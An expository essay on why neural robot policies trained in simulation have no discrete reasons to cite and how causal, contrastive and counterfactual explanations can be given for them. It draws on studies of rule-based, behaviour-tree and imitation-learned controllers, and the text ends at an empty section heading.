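# Why robot policies trained in simulation have no reasons to cite, and what causal explanation they can give

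## Learned policies, simulators, and the difference between a reason and a cause

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses into its next command. In much of today's robotics, that function is a neural network that engineers train in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, before loading it onto a physical machine. People near the machine will sometimes want to know why it stopped, swerved or hit something. An ordinary answer would name a rule, a goal or a belief, but the network contains no explicit record of any of these. Researchers can often give a causal explanation instead, which identifies what made the difference to the action, based on tests of what happens when that factor changes.

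### Training a robot in simulation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Perception*, trained such a policy for a four-legged Unitree robot. An operator sends the robot a velocity, and the policy has to keep it walking at roughly that velocity without hitting anything. At each time step, the policy receives an observation made up of recent joint angles and speeds, the motion and tilt of the body, the operator's command, and the last ten scans from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One part of the network condenses the scans into 251 numbers. A second part combines these with the rest of the observation and outputs twelve target angles for the leg joints, which a simple motor controller then tracks. The network computes these angles from the observation using only arithmetic, governed by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

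Training also needs a reward, a number that scores each moment of simulated behaviour. The main term in Wang and colleagues' reward compares the robot's velocity v with a target, which is the sum of the operator's command and an avoidance velocity. To obtain the avoidance velocity, the training program splits the surroundings into 36 sectors and finds the nearest obstacle in each. For each of these obstacles closer than a threshold (a metre, for instance), it adds a push in the opposite direction that grows as the gap shrinks. The term is exp(−β‖v − (v_command + v_avoid)‖²), which equals 1 when the robot moves at the target velocity and drops towards 0 as the two velocities diverge. Another term rewards open space around the body, and nine small penalties discourage problems such as stumbles, knocks and strained motors. The reward shapes the policy's weights only during training, and the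 trained policy calculates neither the reward nor the avoidance velocity when the robot walks.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, uses rewards to adjust a network's weights. Wang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once. For each observation, the network gives a spread of likely commands and the program draws one at random, so the copies try slightly different movements. After 24 steps, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each command with the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. It makes commands that turned out better than predicted slightly more probable in similar situations and the others slightly less, then the robots walk another 24 steps. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with each further step counting 1 per cent less, so a collision a hundred steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate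 one. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, used the same algorithm and number of simulated robots for a similar machine, the Unitree Go1, whose policy takes in 48 numbers and puts out 12. Training took about three hours.

No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is to randomise the physics. Wang and colleagues varied the simulated robot's mass from 1 kilogram below the nominal value to 5 above it, its motor strength by 20 per cent either way, the friction of the ground from 0.4 to 1.0 and the delay in its body sensors from 5 to 45 milliseconds. They also shifted gravity and replaced a tenth of the laser readings with false short distances. Only commands that work across the whole range earn a high reward on average, and roboticists hope the real robot falls within that range. The survey *What Transfers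 in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the idea to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector purely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects with an accuracy of about 1.5 centimetres. Peng and colleagues extended the method to mass, friction and delay a year later.

Randomising is not always enough. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had serious trouble on hardware until they recorded data from the real motors and trained a small network to reproduce the motors' behaviour in the simulator. After that, the robot stayed on its feet through three kicks of increasing force.

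Wang and colleagues moved their policy to the physical robot without further training and ran 30 trials for each type of obstacle. The policy succeeded in 27 trials with moving people and 21 with obstacles hanging in the air, where the manufacturer's own system succeeded in none. With small obstacles, the manufacturer's system succeeded in all 30 trials and the policy in 25.

Reading a robot's reward as a description of what it will do is risky. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled indoor robot controlled only by a forward speed and a turning rate. One term of the reward encourages yielding. Whenever a pedestrian is within 1.5 metres in a 90-degree zone ahead, the robot is rewarded for staying at or below 0.1 metres per second and penalised for going faster. In simulated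 tests, the best policy kept to that limit in only 32.4 per cent of the time steps in which somebody occupied the zone, so explaining its behaviour by quoting the yielding term as a rule would be wrong about two thirds of the time. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the policy reached its goal in 95.1 per cent of runs, and some planners with higher yielding scores earned them partly by freezing. On the physical robot, the policy mostly steered around people early and stopped when they left no room to pass.

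Policies can also come from imitation. Someone steers the robot or performs the task while a computer records the observations and commands. Engineers then train a network to output the recorded command for each observation, a method roboticists call behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) characterises imitation learning by the learner's incomplete knowledge of the reward. The learner has examples of good conduct but no full scoring rule. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the examples to infer one. A demonstrator who steered wide of a child presumably had a reason, but the recording contains only the sensor readings and the steering, not the reason.

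### Reasons and causes

The four-legged robot failed in dense grass. Wang and colleagues write that it identified the grass beside a narrow passage as "a dangerous obstacle", veered off and ended up in the grass on the other side, where everything around it registered as danger. The same description of a hiker would give a reason, namely that the hiker thought the grass was harmful and wanted to avoid it. The evidence about the robot supports only the narrower claim that laser returns from nearby grass led to sideways motion.

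A reason, as used here, is something the agent counted in favour of acting. A cause is something that made a difference to what happened. When a man slips on ice, his fall has causes, but he has no reason for falling. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers disputed how reasons and causes relate when someone acts on purpose. Many who were influenced by Wittgenstein held that giving a person's reason shows how the action makes sense and does not state a cause.

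Donald Davidson argued against them in a 1963 paper, whose two main claims are set out in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. The first is that a person who acts for a reason has a "pro-attitude", such as a want or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action would serve it. Davidson called this pair a primary reason. The second is that primary reasons are causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he held this because people have many reasons for what they do yet act on only one of them. Suppose a man visits a rich aunt. He is fond of her and would also like to inherit, and he might sincerely give either as his reason for visiting. If he went for the money, something must make that true, and Davidson's answer is that the wish for money caused the visit and the fondness did not.

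Critics objected that wanting to turn on the light cannot cause turning it on, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and the phrase "wanting to turn on the light" already mentions the effect. Davidson replied that the overlap is only in the wording. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, and the fire still had a cause. He had more difficulty with the case of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so badly that his hands slip. His want and his belief caused the letting go, but he did not let go for that reason. So causing the action is not enough to make something the agent's reason. Not everyone accepts, either, that *citing* a reason gives a causal explanation, even if the reason was a cause.

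The part of Davidson's argument that matters for robots is that a reason, however sensible it sounds, explains an action only if it helped produce it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the action. A robot could give a faithful explanation by citing a discrete reason, meaning a separate, nameable rule, goal or belief that its controller used in choosing the action and can report. Some controllers store such items. The actions of other controllers can be explained only by causes, most of which are not reasons.

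People explain one another's actions in both ways. In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), the psychologist Bertram Malle separates explanations that cite the agent's reasons from explanations that cite the background of those reasons, such as upbringing, character or circumstances, which the agent need not have had in mind. If a badminton player walks back to the middle of the court after every shot, we can cite her reason, that she wants to be able to reach the next shot, or the background, that her coach drilled it into her.

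Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, observed the same habit in a four-legged robot with a racket on its arm. They describe the return towards the centre as emergent. Each simulated training episode contained six shots, two seconds apart, and a policy that stayed in a corner would presumably have reached fewer of them. This explanation by background is fairly satisfying. But in Malle's scheme the background works through the agent's reasons, as when the drill gave the player a want and a belief and she acted on them. The robot's movement is explained directly by the training episodes, with no reasons in between.

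### Why this and not that

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Such histories are very long. A robot's slow approach to a doorway depends on its battery, the friction of the floor, the weights of its network and the decision to buy it. In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which brought findings from philosophy and psychology to computer scientists, Tim Miller stresses that people narrow this history by asking contrastive questions of the form "why this and not that?", often leaving the second half unspoken. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) apply the point to robots in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, where they write that a listener wants to know why the event occurred instead of the alternatives.

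An example from Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, shows how much a useful answer to a "why" question depends on the user's unstated expectation. A user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry. The user expected it to go to the refrigerator, so the question is "why the pantry and not the refrigerator?". Sakai and Nagai give two possible answers. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" explains how the situation came about, and "So that you can have a cold carbonated drink when heading out later on" explains the purpose of the trip. They take this division from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who split "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Neither answer would have helped much if the user had expected the robot to stay on its charger.

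### A causal model in one line

A small example makes the idea of a cause exact. Let a robot's speed v, in metres per second, depend on the distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

v = min(1.0, 0.5d)

The robot moves at 0.6 when a person is 1.2 metres away and at 1.0, its top speed, when the person is 3 metres away. The distance therefore explains why the robot moves more slowly in the first case.

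The equation becomes part of a structural causal model once the other variables have equations too. Such a model gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, which stands for everything left out. Suppose people come closer to the robot in corridors than in halls. Write c = 1 for a corridor and c = 0 for a hall, and let

d = 2.8 − 1.8c + u

where u is the noise, the accident of where the person happens to stand. The equations are independent mechanisms, so that replacing one leaves the others as they were.

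An intervention is such a replacement. It sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, and the rest of the system responds. The robot's logs will show low speeds in corridors, and someone who only reads logs might conclude that corridors slow it down. Keep the robot in the corridor, set d to 3, and it moves at 1.0. The corridor mattered only because it brought people near. The direction of the arrow matters as well. If an observer *sees* the robot moving at 0.6, the person must be 1.2 metres away; if an operator *holds* the speed at 0.6, nothing follows about where the person is. Causal notation keeps these apart by writing P(d | v) for seeing and P(d | do(v)) for doing. (Over several seconds speed does affect distance, because the robot approaches. A fuller model would need separate variables for each moment.)

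Researchers also intervene on the training. Vaglio and colleagues retrained their network in a simulator that showed each pedestrian as a plain disc instead of two moving feet. In tests, the retrained version was responsible for collisions in 24.5 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the original. The change explains why one policy is worse than the other, but not why any particular collision happened.

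To explain a particular event, we use a counterfactual: what would have happened in the same episode had one thing been different. Suppose the robot was in a corridor, the person was 1.2 metres away and the speed was 0.6. Would the robot have gone faster in a hall? We first solve for the noise using the observed distance: 1.2 = 2.8 − 1.8 + u, so u = 0.2. We then change c to 0 but keep u the same, so that the answer applies to this episode rather than to halls in general. Recomputing gives d = 3.0 and v = 1.0, so the robot would have gone faster.

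Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues arrange seeing, doing and imagining as three levels. They illustrate the upper two with questions about a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is on the second level because it asks about an intervention, and "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is on the third because it asks about a counterfactual. They place explanation on the third level, where Marfil and colleagues also put the question "Why did I do this instead of that?"

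The model also shows why the contrast has to be explicit. The speed was 0.6 rather than 1.0 because the person was closer than 2 metres, the distance at which the speed reaches its limit. It was 0.6 rather than zero because the person was not touching the robot, which is the only case in which this formula gives zero. At a distance of 3 metres, moving the person half a metre either way does not change the speed, so the speed limit is the better explanation. If two people both stand 1.2 metres away, moving one of them farther away leaves the speed at 0.6, but it would be odd to conclude that neither slowed the robot down. The investigator has to move both, or remove one before moving the other.

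Anyone who can set the distance and read off the speed can run these tests without seeing the formula. This is true whether an engineer typed the formula into the controller or a network learned to behave that way in training, though only the engineer's controller also has a line of code to quote.

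## A robot that can cite its reasons: rule-based and behaviour-tree controllers

Some programs, called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, store wants and beliefs of the kind Davidson had in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes one whose goal is to get coffee. It can go to the kitchen if it has a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. If it picks up its own card to go to the kitchen and someone asks why, it works up through the goals above that action and returns six items: it wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, it had a card of its own, Ann was out, it ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee, and it ranks using its own card above borrowing one. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it returns only that it had its own card and prefers using it to borrowing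 one, because the other four items apply equally to both cards.

### Scores with names: SemaFORR and WHY

SemaFORR, a navigation program for indoor robots, is built from named procedures called Advisors. Each Advisor rates possible moves from a single point of view, so the reasons can conflict. Epstein and Korpan (2019), in *Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model*, call the Advisors "right reasons", and the FORR in the name stands for "FOr the Right Reasons". Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, added a program that turns the ratings into sentences.

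At each step SemaFORR chooses among a few forward moves or a few turns. It applies fixed rules first. If the target is in clear view, the robot goes towards it. The rules also eliminate any move that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. If the rules don't decide the move, the other Advisors each score every remaining move from 0 to 10, and SemaFORR takes the move with the highest total.

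Korpan and colleagues work through a decision with four Advisors and four moves, where move 4 is to roll forward 1.6 metres:

| Advisor and its aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Support for move 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom: stay far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey: use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
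| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

Move 4 wins by a single point. To explain it, WHY calculates how far each Advisor's score for the move stands out from that Advisor's other scores:

t = (score for this move − mean of the Advisor's scores) / their standard deviation

Greedy's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so its support is (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. ElbowRoom also gave the move 10, but its support is only 0.71 because it scored two other moves nearly as high. WHY translates values above 1.5 as "really want" and those from 0.75 to 1.5 as "want", with matching phrases for opposition, and leaves out anything weaker. A template puts the opposing Advisors after "although" and the supporting ones after "because". The resulting sentence begins "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been", continues with the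 decision "to move forward a lot", and ends "because I want to get close to our target".

The sentence passes the causal test from the previous section because, without Greedy's scores, move 3 would have won by 20 points to 12. But it is incomplete because it omits ElbowRoom, without which moves 3 and 4 would have tied.

WHY can also answer "why not?" questions by citing the Advisors whose support differs most between the chosen move and the alternative. If asked about move 2, it answers that move 2 would have led somewhere new but move 4 gets closer to the target. If asked about move 3, it cites Convey instead of Explorer, so the answer depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind.

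WHY's statements about its own confidence are less well founded. It measures conflict among the Advisors as 2p(1 − p), where p is their average score for the chosen move divided by 10. If every Advisor scored a move 5, they would agree exactly, but the formula would give its maximum of 0.5 and WHY would output "My reasons conflict". By this measure, the Advisors disagreed in 67 per cent of the scored decisions on a simulated trip to 230 destinations across a large office floor. Korpan and colleagues chose the cut-offs for the phrases after examining thousands of decisions, and had not yet tested the sentences on people.

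SemaFORR also learns a map of open regions, doors and useful routes from its travels, and several Advisors use that map to score moves. SemaFORR can still cite its reasons because its designers decided beforehand what kinds of things it could learn and named each one.

Korpan and colleagues also suggest running SemaFORR alongside another controller and explaining that controller's choices by citing whichever Advisors favour them. This would lose the main merit of WHY, which is that the Advisors it cites helped make the choice. The other controller would have chosen without them, so their reasons might support the choice but would not explain why the controller made it.

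### Searching a behaviour tree for causes

Many robots run on behaviour trees, controllers that repeatedly work through a tree of conditions and actions from the top. Each pass is a *tick*, and every node that runs returns Success, Failure or Running. A delivery robot's tree might have two branches. The left branch is a *sequence* that checks whether the door is open and, if it is, drives the robot through. The right branch asks someone for help. A *fallback* node joins the branches and tries the right one only if the left one fails.

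An engineer can read such a tree, but a passer-by can't, and a large tree is hard for anyone to read. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) therefore turns the tree into a structural causal model. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and action nodes get a third for the action chosen. Many of the model's equations follow from the shape of the tree. A node in a sequence runs only if its left-hand neighbour succeeded, and a node in a fallback runs only if that neighbour failed. In either case, the leftmost node runs whenever its parent does.

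Engineers have to specify which facts about the world each node reads, which ones it can change, and how those facts affect one another, because the behaviour tree's shape doesn't show this. Since an action can change a fact that a later node reads, the model has separate variables for the fact before and after the action. While the robot works, a program records every change in these facts, along with each node's result and action. To answer a later question about a particular moment, the program replays the record up to that point to restore the values at the time.

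The question takes the form "why A and not B?". The program finds the variables upstream of A and tries every alternative value of each one in turn, recomputing everything downstream to check whether B results. If no single change produces B, it tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a fixed limit. It returns all the solutions that need the fewest changes.

Suppose the door is shut and someone asks why the door check failed instead of succeeding. Four things can affect the result: whether the fallback ran, whether the sequence ran, whether the check itself ran, and whether the door was open. Preventing any of the three nodes from running changes the result to "Invalid", the status of a node that never ran, but the question was about success. Opening the door changes the result to "Success", so the check failed because the door was shut. This is Love and colleagues' toy example,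 relabelled in everyday terms.

Their larger example is a robot that shows people a series of symbols to repeat from memory. A caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of showing the series again. The answer is that the player's frustration was 0.8, and the robot would have shown the series again if it had been 0.7 or below. The caregiver can then ask why frustration was so high, and the search can follow the causes back into earlier ticks.

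To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a simulation, changed one starting fact and ran it again. They found the first point where the behaviour differed, asked the program about it, and checked whether the answers included the fact they had changed. On randomly generated trees, 687 of 1,800 changes altered the behaviour, and the program found the cause in all 687. In the memory game, with a tree of 33 nodes and a causal model of 177 variables, it found the cause in all 196 cases, in about half a second on average.

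The perfect score is unsurprising, because undoing the change restores the original behaviour and an exhaustive search through an accurate model is almost bound to find it. Here the model matched the rules of the simulation. With a real player, the robot can only estimate frustration, and if engineers leave a link out of the model, the search can't find the causes behind it. The method also assumes that nothing happens by chance. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) lists handling uncertainty and turning spoken questions into formal ones as future work. Another drawback is the number of answers the method can give to a single question, which for the memory game averaged almost ten and reached 37.

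Love and colleagues gave the same information to two language models, which named the changed fact in 6 to 53 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. The smaller model regularly cited variables that didn't exist. Neither was large by current standards, so a leading model of late 2026 might do much better. Even then, nothing would guarantee that its answer was right.

### Choosing an explainer, and looking up the answer

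A household robot usually combines several programs, and someone who asks why it didn't bring the coffee won't know which one was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each program its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which explainer should answer. If a skill has just failed or the plan is invalid, the selector goes straight to the relevant explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses based on the question. On a TIAGo robot in a studio apartment, the selector chose correctly for 179 of 180 questions. Its one error came after the planner had left out a trip to the living room. The selector sent the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?" to the navigation explainer, which had no useful information.

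That figure measures only whether the question reached the right explainer. To check the answers themselves, three of the paper's authors rated them without knowing which system had produced them. They found that 93 per cent of HEXAR's answers gave the root cause and contained nothing false, compared with 66 per cent for a single language model reading all the logs and 67 per cent for a system that consulted every explainer and merged the results. The merged answers often failed because the planning explainer reported problems that didn't exist. HEXAR's explainer for asking people for help searches a causal model, but the ones for planning and navigation are language models.

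*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a simpler system that needs no search, for a robot in a retirement home. Whenever a condition in the behaviour tree changes what the robot does, the program adds a row to a log with the time, the effect and the causes. One row records that the robot started offering Jose the menu because it had detected him, he had no menu yet and it wasn't time for therapy. When someone asks a question, a trained classifier matches it to an event, and the program looks up the latest row for that event. A hand-written dictionary turns the entries into English, which a language model then rewords to suit a relative, a resident or a technician.

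That last step can introduce errors. In one example, the program's draft stated that a resident named Alberto had not *ordered* any food. The version for his family said the robot had noticed that he "had not eaten yet", which does not follow. All 30 people in a preference test chose that version over three others. In another example, the draft stated only that the robot was moving around to look for opportunities to perform a task. The rewording added that it might help "by reminding him of his medication schedule", and 26 of the 30 preferred it. Most participants were university staff imagining themselves in the roles, so the test reveals little about real residents, but it does show that people can prefer an explanation containing details that nobody recorded.

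In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers to full ones. But explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse.

### What the guarantee covers

Explanations drawn from a controller's own parts are faithful by construction because they cite what the controller used. WHY reads the scores that SemaFORR adds up, the causal search runs the tree's own functions, and the log's causes come from the tree's conditions. This guarantee doesn't cover a language model's rewording or an engineer's assumptions about how frustration affects a player.

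It also comes at a price, since somebody has to supply the rules. That need not mean typing them all in. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) uses small language models to generate behaviour trees, and *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists other methods that start from demonstrations, planners or learned policies. If the robot then runs on the generated tree, it really does check those conditions and can cite them. Why the tree contains those conditions and not others is a question about whatever generated it. (Fitting a tree to imitate a policy that stays in control is another matter, since the tree then isn't what moves the robot.)

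Some parts of a robot may also be learned. HEXAR's robot recommends pizzas using a small classifier trained on recipes, and the explainer estimates which ingredient most influenced the choice instead of reporting the classifier's steps. A behaviour tree can contain a neural network, too. An action node called "walk to the door" might hand control to a policy like the one Wang and colleagues trained for their four-legged robot. The tree would show why the robot set off for the door, but not why it swerved on the way.

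Love and colleagues' search could also explain some decisions made without rules, because it only needs to run a node with altered inputs, not read its code. In the memory game, the node that decides whether to repeat a series reads six named facts, including the player's frustration and number of errors. If a deterministic network made that decision, the search could still find which fact would change the decision if it were different, and that would be a causal explanation. The search would be much harder to apply to the walking policy, because changing a single laser reading would seldom make a noticeable difference or mean anything to the person who asked.

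## Why a network trained in simulation has no reasons to cite

The four-legged robot from the first section probably has no discrete reason to report for swerving on its way to the door, because of how its controller learned and acts. A proof published in 2020 also shows that an agent's learned values are not always enough to determine what it expected an action to achieve.

### From the reward to the command

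Wang and colleagues' training program rewarded the robot for moving away from nearby obstacles, but the reward affected the robot only by changing its weights, so keeping its distance was not the robot's reason for swerving. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) describes the reward as a number that trains the choices made before it arrived. If an engineer rewrote the reward after training to favour collisions, the finished policy would issue exactly the same commands. But if the engineer reversed the scores of Greedy, the part of SemaFORR that favours moves towards the target, a robot running SemaFORR might well make a different next move.

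It is also hard to identify the choice that a reason would explain. The coffee-fetching agent in the previous section chose between a kitchen, an office and a shop, whereas the walking policy outputs twelve joint angles many times a second. At 50 commands a second, a two-second swerve consists of 1,200 joint angles, and there may be no single command at which the robot stopped going straight. Policies for robot arms often take the same form. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) define one in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* as a function from camera images, the robot's current state and a written instruction to joint angles and a gripper opening. The question "Why left and not straight on?" is about a whole movement, and nothing in such a function compares whole movements.

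No single part of the network corresponds to a consideration, either. Even the small network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) has about 67,000 weights, for four inputs and two possible actions. Most of those weights can affect any given choice. Unlike Greedy, a single weight has no name that an explanation could use, and deleting it would usually shift many outputs slightly. Researchers have found goal-like signals inside some networks, so the lack of labels doesn't prove that there are none. But people have to discover such signals by experiment, because the controller can't report them.

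Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour, so watching the robot isn't enough to identify its goal. The badminton robot moves back towards the centre of the court after a shot. A reward for reaching as many shots as possible would encourage this, and so would a reward for standing in the middle between shots. If every shot landed in the left corner, the first reward would favour waiting there, while the second would still favour the middle. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result by Amin and Singh that determining a reward fully requires knowing the best behaviour in several environments, but a bystander has usually seen the robot in only one.

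### The outcome behind an action value

Some trained agents store numbers that look more like reasons. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Because the value estimates future reward, one might hope to trace it back to the outcome that made the action attractive.

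Yau and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to produce a post-hoc interpretation, meaning an account of the expected future worked out from the values after training. Their theorem is about Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. If such a process has more than one optimal policy, they write, "it is not possible to produce a post-hoc interpretation due to value ambiguity".

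A counterexample proves that the value of a state doesn't always reveal which route an agent would take from it. Suppose an agent can first go up or down, and neither move earns a reward. If it went up, going up again earns a reward of 2 and going down earns 1. If it went down, going down again earns 2 and going up earns 1. With no discounting, both first moves are worth 2, so the starting state is worth 2 whichever route the agent would take.

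The same ambiguity can affect a single action in two different worlds. Suppose "move left" leads a warehouse robot in two steps to shelf A in one warehouse and to shelf B in another. Reaching either shelf pays 1, and the discount is 0.9 per step. The first step pays nothing and the second pays 1, so in both warehouses

Q(start, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Someone who has only the 0.9 can't tell which shelf the robot expected to reach.

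Despite the theorem, anyone who knows the warehouse's layout can work out where the robot will end up by following the best action from each state to the next, as long as no two actions tie. But this may not be the future that the policy's values were based on. If the robot trained in the first warehouse and then moved to the second, following the best actions would lead to shelf B, although the 0.9 came from rewards at shelf A.

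The walking policy outputs joint angles directly, without even calculating action values. Its critic predicted future reward during training, but that prediction was also a single number, and many different futures could produce the same number.

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the missing information while the agent is learning. The standard Q-learning update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

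Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. Alongside each action value, the program keeps what they call a belief map, H(s, a). This is a table of how often the agent should expect to visit every state and take every action from then on, with later visits discounted. Its update copies the one above:

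H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) puts a 1 in the table for the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. If both tables start at zero, the action value equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its corresponding reward, throughout training. For "move left" in the first warehouse, the finished map has a 1 for the move itself and 0.9 for the step to shelf A. In the second warehouse, the 0.9 is at shelf B, so the maps differ even though the action values are equal.

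They tested the method on three small standard problems. One agent learned a simplified blackjack over 500,000 games. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for drawing a card showed it drawing until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. Another agent, trained on a small fixed set of recorded games, stopped drawing too early, and its map gave too much weight to going bust. Simulating the agent's future games would not have revealed this.

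In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the map at first showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to a single shortest path during the trip. Comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions answers a contrastive question about their expected outcomes. In one case the two maps showed different but equally good routes, as in the theorem.

The guarantee of consistency holds for tables but not for deep networks, because a network's weights start at random values instead of zero. Yau and colleagues trained deep versions that gave plausible maps, but they warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention. Size is another obstacle. Their pole-balancing map covered 162 states. If we divided each of the 48 inputs to Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's walking policy into two ranges, there would be about 280 trillion states. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a few named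 concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

An exact map records the future summed up in each action value, but it is still not quite a discrete reason, because the agent compares the values and never uses the map.

### When the demonstrator had a reason

In imitation learning, a network copies the actions of a person who had reasons for them, but it may not respond to what the person responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can match the driver by braking only when the light is on. When the network drives on its own, nobody else presses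 the brake to turn on the light, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well. If the first network did brake, "because there was a pedestrian" would give the human driver's reason, not the cause of the network's action.

They tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one network the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the demonstrator's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, yet scored lower when it played.

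de Haan and colleagues also point to an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues with a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two drove, it covered only 54 per cent of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though the results varied widely).

De Haan and colleagues propose to fix this by intervention. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then run it with different inputs switched off and choose the combination that yields the most reward. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method requires inputs that represent the relevant factors separately, and raw camera images do not.

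Other researchers have found the same problem in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies networks that receive past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot that learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer training towards the relevant parts of an image. Learning a reward from people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after people had compared large numbers of movements.

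Guo and colleagues encountered a version of the problem when they added a small correcting network to a large robot model. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's command and the model's. They prove that if the small network also receives the model's command, it can cancel out the model's part, so its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's entire command from scratch. Without that input, the success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent after two hours of human data.

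They call the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also note that some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame feedback, in which an imitator's mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered.

Training by trial and error in a simulator gives some protection against misleading cues, because a policy that waited for its own brake light to come on before braking would crash and earn little reward. It wouldn't protect against a cue that was reliable throughout the simulator but unreliable outside it.

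### What highlighted inputs show

Engineers who want to know what a network responds to often identify the inputs that most influence its output. Some methods change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Others calculate how steeply the output would change with each input. Either kind might show that the driving network depends on the dashboard light.

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that highlighting can show which features led to a particular action, but not how the action serves a longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows. Dazeley and colleagues put such explanations on the lowest level of their scale, where an explanation covers only the system's reaction to its input.

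When Wang and colleagues' robot veered away from the grass, a highlighted scan would presumably have marked the laser returns from the grass. But their reward encouraged both avoiding obstacles and seeking open space, so the highlights would not show whether the robot was avoiding the grass or heading for the gap beside it.

Methods based on steepness can also miss causes. In the first section's example, the robot was already at top speed when it was 3 metres from a person. These methods would therefore not highlight the person, even though moving the person to within a metre would at least halve the robot's speed.

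### People who invent their reasons

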